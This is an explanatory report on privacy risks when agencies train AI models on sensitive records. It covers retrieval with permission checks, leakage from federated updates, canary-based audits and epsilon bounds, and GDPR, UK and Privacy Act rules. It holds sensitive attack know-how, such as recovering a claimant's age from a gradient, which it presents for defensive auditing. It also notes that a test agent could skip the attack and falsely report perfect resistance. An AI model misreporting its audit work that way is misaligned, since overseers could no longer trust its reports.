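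Models built for smaller groups of users tend to memorise more because they train on fewer records. Anyone with access to a model could extract whatever it had memorised, even if the rules allowed them to read only some of the underlying files. An agency can revoke an analyst's access to a model as soon as the analyst changes jobs, but if officials raise a report's classification, they have to retrain every model at a lower level that was trained on it.

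### Retrieval that checks each user's rights

The agency could also leave the records out of training and rely on retrieval-augmented generation instead. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes for Fortune how companies adapt it for secret material. An access-controlled version works as follows:

1. The analyst signs in and asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf.
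2. The system identifies which documents the analyst may read.
3. It searches only those documents for passages related to the question.
4. It adds those passages to the prompt of a commercial model running on secure servers.
5. The model writes an answer, and the system deletes the session.

The permission check in step 2 has to come before the model writes an answer, because an answer based on a search of every file could already include a forbidden fact. With this order, an analyst cleared only for Iraq can't get the China files through the model, however they phrase the question.

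Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told Fortune that training one assistant on all of an agency's secrets would mean "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond now runs Unstructured, which prepares files for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in agencies using retrieval instead. His argument is still sound, because a model can't repeat a document it has neither trained on nor received in a prompt. But most of the evidence German gives for how well these products work comes from people who sell them.

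Retrieval keeps documents from the wrong users only if the access permissions are set correctly. Many organisations have folders that too many people can open, and a search tool makes it much easier to find what is in them. A user who is allowed to read a thousand minor reports can also ask for a summary that reveals something more sensitive than any one report. The search index, saved prompts and temporary copies all contain information from the documents and need the same protection. If a supplier later trains a model on the saved prompts, any secrets in them become part of its training data, which retrieval was meant to prevent.

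Retrieval also cannot replace every trained model. It suits questions whose answers are in a few documents, such as when a claimant last reported a change of address, so it is a strong alternative to fine-tuning a chatbot on case files. It is a poor alternative to training a risk model, because the benefits agency has to learn patterns from all 50,000 past claims to estimate the risk of overpayment.

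### Federated training

Agencies that want a joint risk model without a central database can use federated training, which usually works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends the current parameters, θ, to every agency.
2. Each agency trains the model on its own records and calculates how the parameters changed.
3. The agencies return these changes, called updates.
4. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to agencies with more records, and repeats the process.

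In symbols, if agency k has n_k of the n records and returns the update Δ_k,

new θ = θ + Σ (n_k / n) × Δ_k

This removes the single store that an intruder could copy, but attacks on the finished model still work because it has learned from everyone's records.

The updates can also reveal records. In logistic regression, a simple risk formula, the gradient that one claim contributes for each field is

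(p − y) × the claimant's value for that field

where p is the predicted probability of an overpayment and y is 1 if there was one and 0 if not. The formula also has a constant term, whose gradient is just p − y. Suppose an agency sends the gradient for the fisherman's claim alone, with p at 0.1 and y at 1. The constant's gradient is −0.9, the one for age is −30.6 and the one for household size is −5.4. Dividing the last two by −0.9 gives his exact age, 34, and his household of six.

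Agencies normally combine many claims before they send anything, which hides most but not all of these values in a total. If the table has a yes-or-no column for fishermen and he is the only one, every other claim adds zero to that column's gradient, so the total is still −0.9. It can be negative only if his outcome was 1, so anyone who sees it learns that the agency overpaid its only fisherman. Larger networks and longer training between updates make the calculation harder, but the attack on jointly trained boosted trees showed that a participant can sometimes recover much of another's table.

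Secure aggregation hides each agency's update from the coordinator. The tax agency might add a random number to each value it sends, while the benefits agency subtracts the same number. Neither message reveals an update on its own, but the random numbers cancel in the total. With only two agencies, either can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. If the fisherman is the only one in any agency's records, his −0.9 remains in the total however many agencies take part. Hiding it requires noise, so agencies often consider combining federated training with differential privacy.

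This form of federated training also assumes that every agency holds the same columns about different people, so it cannot link one person's records across agencies. To train on Ruth's tax, benefits and health records together, the agencies would first have to work out which records belong to her. Unless they use cryptographic matching, each agency can learn who appears in the others' files before any training begins.

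## Testing a model before release, and the legal rules

An agency should attack its own model before releasing it, whatever protections it chooses. It can check every guess the attack makes against the training records, and add artificial records before training to make leaks easier to measure.

### An audit in six steps

For the benefits agency's risk model, an audit could go as follows:

1. Write down who might attack the model and what each of them would have. A caseworker sees scores, a contractor holds the files, and a claimant's former partner may know most of the claimant's details.
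2. Invent some claimants to serve as canaries. Put a random half of them in the training data and keep the rest out.
3. Train the model exactly as planned for release, then run the strongest attack available to each person on the list.
4. Run the same attacks on similar real claimants whom the agency left out of training, to find the population baseline.
5. Report the results for the most exposed claimants as well as the average.
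6. Repeat the audit after every update.

The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, can help with the first step. They list people who might identify someone in supposedly anonymous data, such as rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists and foreign intelligence agencies. The EDPB warns against ruling anyone out for lack of motive, because motives change and people also identify others by accident.

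Canaries should resemble the people most at risk. An invented claimant with an ordinary history reveals little about that risk, so some canaries should have rare combinations of facts and some should have several claims. But dozens of false overpayments could distort a model used in decisions about real people. The agency can avoid this by planting the canaries in the training data for a separate copy of the model, trained in the same way but used only for testing.

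The right attack depends on what the agency plans to share.

| What the agency will share | Attacks to run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or labels | A likelihood-ratio membership test; trying each value of a sensitive field | The same attacks on claimants left out of training |
| The file of a decision forest | Rebuilding the training table from the counts | A table filled in from population figures |
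| A language model fine-tuned on case notes | Openings of real notes, in every language that staff use; large random samples | The same prompts on a model that never saw those notes |

In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, suggests starting with the easiest attacks. If one succeeds, the organisation can stop there and assume that an attacker could extract every type of data in the training set just as easily, or it can continue testing to find out which types are actually at risk. For example, a hospital that finds simple prompts can extract public web text from its language model might still want to know whether patients' notes are harder to extract.

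The agency can use half of its reference models to identify the most exposed claimants and the other half to measure their exposure, because the highest of many noisy estimates can be high by chance. To compare groups fairly, it should score every group against the same non-members, as Sun and colleagues did in their subgroup audits.

A model needs retesting after an update because the update can expose different people's data, and further fine-tuning can bring back details that seemed to be lost. An unchanged model also needs retesting from time to time, since attacks improve and outsiders gain access to more data.

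### A lower bound on epsilon

An audit can also test a supplier's claim about differential privacy. If an attack detects a record more often than the claimed epsilon allows, the claim is false. Rearranging the two limits on membership inference gives

ε ≥ log((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate)

ε ≥ log((1 − false-alarm rate − δ) / (1 − detection rate))

and the auditor uses the larger result.

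Suppose the agency trains 1,000 small models, 500 with one invented claimant's record and 500 without it. The attack reports that the claimant is present in 200 of the first group and 10 of the second, so the detection rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. Dividing one by the other gives 20, and log 20 is about 3.0. But both rates are estimates. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses a more cautious calculation, which replaces each rate with the least favourable value that is consistent with the data. With 95% confidence, the detection rate here is at least 35.7% and the false-alarm rate at most 3.6%. If delta is negligible,

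ε ≥ log(0.357 / 0.036) ≈ 2.3

A supplier who promised an epsilon of 1 per record has therefore made an error in the mathematics or the software, but a promise of 8 might be correct. The auditor has to choose the attack before seeing these results, because someone who tries 20 attacks and reports only the best can appear to find a leak by chance.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. If the attack had flagged ten models in each group, it would have shown only that epsilon is at least zero, which is true of every model. The attack may have been weak, or the invented claimant may have been too ordinary to memorise. The number of trials also limits the lower bound that a test can show, even when every guess is right, as *UniAud* (2025) points out. With 500 models in each group, a perfect attack could show only that epsilon is at least 4.9.

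Few agencies could afford to train a large network 1,000 times. Newer audits plant many canaries in a single training run and count how many the attacker correctly sorts into members and non-members. According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), such an audit costs about as much as training the model once. But the lower bound can be less tight, as *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) acknowledges. The canaries' results are also not independent, because they all affect the same model. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a toolkit for these calculations, warns that this undermines one common way of computing confidence intervals.

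*Detectability without Interference* (2026) shows how loose these bounds can be. In one-run audits of image classifiers trained with an epsilon of 1, every type of canary gave a lower bound close to zero. In one comparison at an epsilon of 10, the average bounds were only 0.72 and 0.98. The audits cannot show whether the models leaked far less than their guarantee allowed or the attacks missed most of the leakage.

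### An automated test for image models

Model inversion is harder to score than membership inference because someone has to judge what a reconstructed image reveals. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, automated that judgement for military image classifiers. Their software reconstructs at least ten images for each class, has a vision-language model describe them, and calculates four percentages:

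- quality loss: how often a separate classifier puts the reconstructions in the right class
- feature loss: how often the descriptions lead to the right class name
- label loss: how often a vision-language model matches the images themselves to the right name
- model-stealing loss: how accurately an imitation, trained partly on the reconstructions, classifies the original training images

The average is the model's risk score. Below 55% is low risk, 55% to 65% is medium, and anything higher is high.

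In tests on pictures of everyday objects and animals, VGG16, an older network, was rated high risk, and ResNet50, a newer one, was rated low. The rating also depends on the attack, since VGG16 scored 60.7%, or medium risk, with a different inversion method.

A classifier of military vehicles had a comfortably low score of 41%. Its quality loss was 100%, but its label loss was only 26%, probably in part because the standard vision-language models recognised military vehicles poorly. When the researchers fine-tuned their tools on the vehicle images, the score rose to 46%. An enemy with better tools might therefore learn more than expected from the original rating.

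The pipeline measures what an attacker can learn about classes, such as which vehicles an army has taught a system to recognise, but not whether a particular photograph leaked. The score also has no population baseline, since it does not subtract the imitation model's accuracy on the training images before that model learned from the reconstructions.

### AI agents as auditors

Many agencies have no one who can carry out these attacks. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the work. Each agent received a trained medical model, patient data and a written specification, and had to write and run its own code. The specification covered a membership attack, two tests of how easily small changes to a patient's data alter a prediction, and a check on whether the model's stated probabilities were accurate.

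| Agent | Successful runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

The task was easier than a real audit because the specification included pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of each attack. To succeed, an agent had to match reference scores within a set margin. The reference membership attack was at most about 52% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so an agent that skipped the attack and reported perfect resistance would have passed that part. The experiment therefore shows that agents can follow an audit plan cheaply, but it doesn't show that they can find a leak.

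All three agents were already less capable than the best available when Eniolade ran the tests in June 2026, so newer ones can probably do more. An attacker who has a model's files and some similar records could also give an agent the same instructions, and the successful agents cost less than a dollar per run. Strong attacks on large networks would still need expensive reference models, but attackers no longer need much programming skill.

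### Whether a model contains personal data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not apply to anonymous information. But Reel and colleagues warned that a trained model may contain personal data. If it does, an agency needs a legal basis for sharing the model and may have to answer requests from people who want to see or delete their data.

Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB in 2024 whether trained models are always anonymous. The Board answered no in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model designed to provide data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could

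- extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or
- obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

For a model to fall outside the GDPR as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries must both be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. If a model is trained on the records of 50,000 claimants, one exposed claimant can therefore bring the whole model under the GDPR. Regulators must consider every method reasonably likely to be used by the agency or anyone else, including people who were never meant to have the model.

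The Board accepts that a model that only staff can access may need less testing than a public one. It treats a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. An agency that claims its model is anonymous should be able to show who tested it, how, and with what results. If the evidence is inadequate, a regulator can find that the agency breached the GDPR's accountability rule without proof that anything leaked.

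The Opinion does not quantify "insignificant", set a maximum epsilon or require testers to run any particular attack. It also does not require a population baseline, so a regulator could count a correct guess against a model even if the person's record did not contribute to the guess. The GDPR excludes national security, and a separate directive covers most police work, so the Opinion does not directly govern a model trained on intelligence reports.

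If a model still contains personal data, an agency that receives it from another organisation has to check appropriately that the developer did not train it unlawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training should not by itself make later use unlawful under the GDPR.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the EU's highest court decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case about data in which codes had replaced names. The court held that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*).

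The EDPB draft applies this principle to anonymisation in general. By its reasoning, a benefits model might be anonymous for a university that has no means of identifying claimants, but not for the agency that holds their files or for a contractor working on the agency's behalf. A contract that forbids attacks would not be enough to make a model anonymous, because people can break or change contracts. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

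EU governments have also been negotiating wider changes to the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in October 2026 they agreed to keep its current definition of personal data. That was their position for talks with the European Parliament and the Commission, not a final law.

### French and UK guidance

The CNIL gives more practical detail than the EDPB. It expects an analysis of every model trained on personal data and, in most cases, attack tests. Warning signs include rare or duplicated records, many parameters for the amount of data, overfitting, and fine-tuning on personal data. The CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' locations and medical histories. If a few patients come from thinly represented areas, that alone is enough reason to test the model.

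The CNIL also distinguishes a model from the system around it. If an agency filters the system's output and prevents users from accessing the model's weights, their use of the system may fall outside the GDPR even though the model is still covered. The agency must always test the complete system by attacking it to support that claim.

If someone later extracts personal data, the agency may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours, and the CNIL can order it to retrain or withdraw the model. An agency that tested properly and documented its work may not be at fault if an unforeseeable new attack succeeds. Neither the CNIL nor the EDPB sets a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

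The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and EDPB opinions do not bind its regulator, the ICO. According to Hogan Lovells' *Model inversion and membership inference*, the ICO has warned about membership inference, using the example of a model that is trained on hospital records and reveals who visited the hospital. But the ICO's *About this guidance* describes its existing AI guidance as advice and good practice, not a statutory code.

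Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, to write a code on AI and personal data, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). The code was still unfinished in August. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects the final code to become the benchmark for good practice. It puts the maximum fine under existing law at £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. UK legislation itself does not specify when a trained model contains personal data or which attacks an agency must run.

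### The Privacy Act and federal contracts

In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 protects a "record", meaning information about a person that includes their name or another identifier. Most of its duties apply only to records in a "system of records", from which an agency retrieves them by name or identifier. The benefits agency's original claims files would normally qualify, so giving them to a company for training would require the claimants' consent or an exception such as a routine use. A contractor that runs a system of records for an agency must also follow the Act.

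The US Privacy Act of 1974 does not mention trained models, and its definitions fit them poorly. A risk model's parameters are not filed under anyone's name, and a caseworker gets a score by entering facts about a claimant. A chatbot that repeats someone's case notes when a user types their name looks more like a system of records, but the Act's text does not settle whether it is one. A claimant's right to see and correct a file may therefore not extend to what a model memorised from it. The Act also generally protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out most asylum seekers and visa applicants.

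In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It directs agencies to write contracts that permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data, or outputs produced from it, to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. Such a contract would stop a chatbot company from adding caseworkers' prompts to the training data for its next public model without that consent.

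The rule does not prevent a vendor from training a model for the agency's own use, or require anyone to test that model for memorised records. It excludes national security systems, so it would not govern the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires testing before agencies use AI for high-impact decisions, but the testing does not have to include membership-inference or extraction attacks.

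An agency can fill some of these gaps in its contracts. Hogan Lovells suggests banning vendors from training on a customer's data, or specifying which data they may use and reserving the right to evaluate their models. A benefits agency could also require the vendor to plant canaries, hand over the audit results, and delete every copy of the weights when the contract ends.
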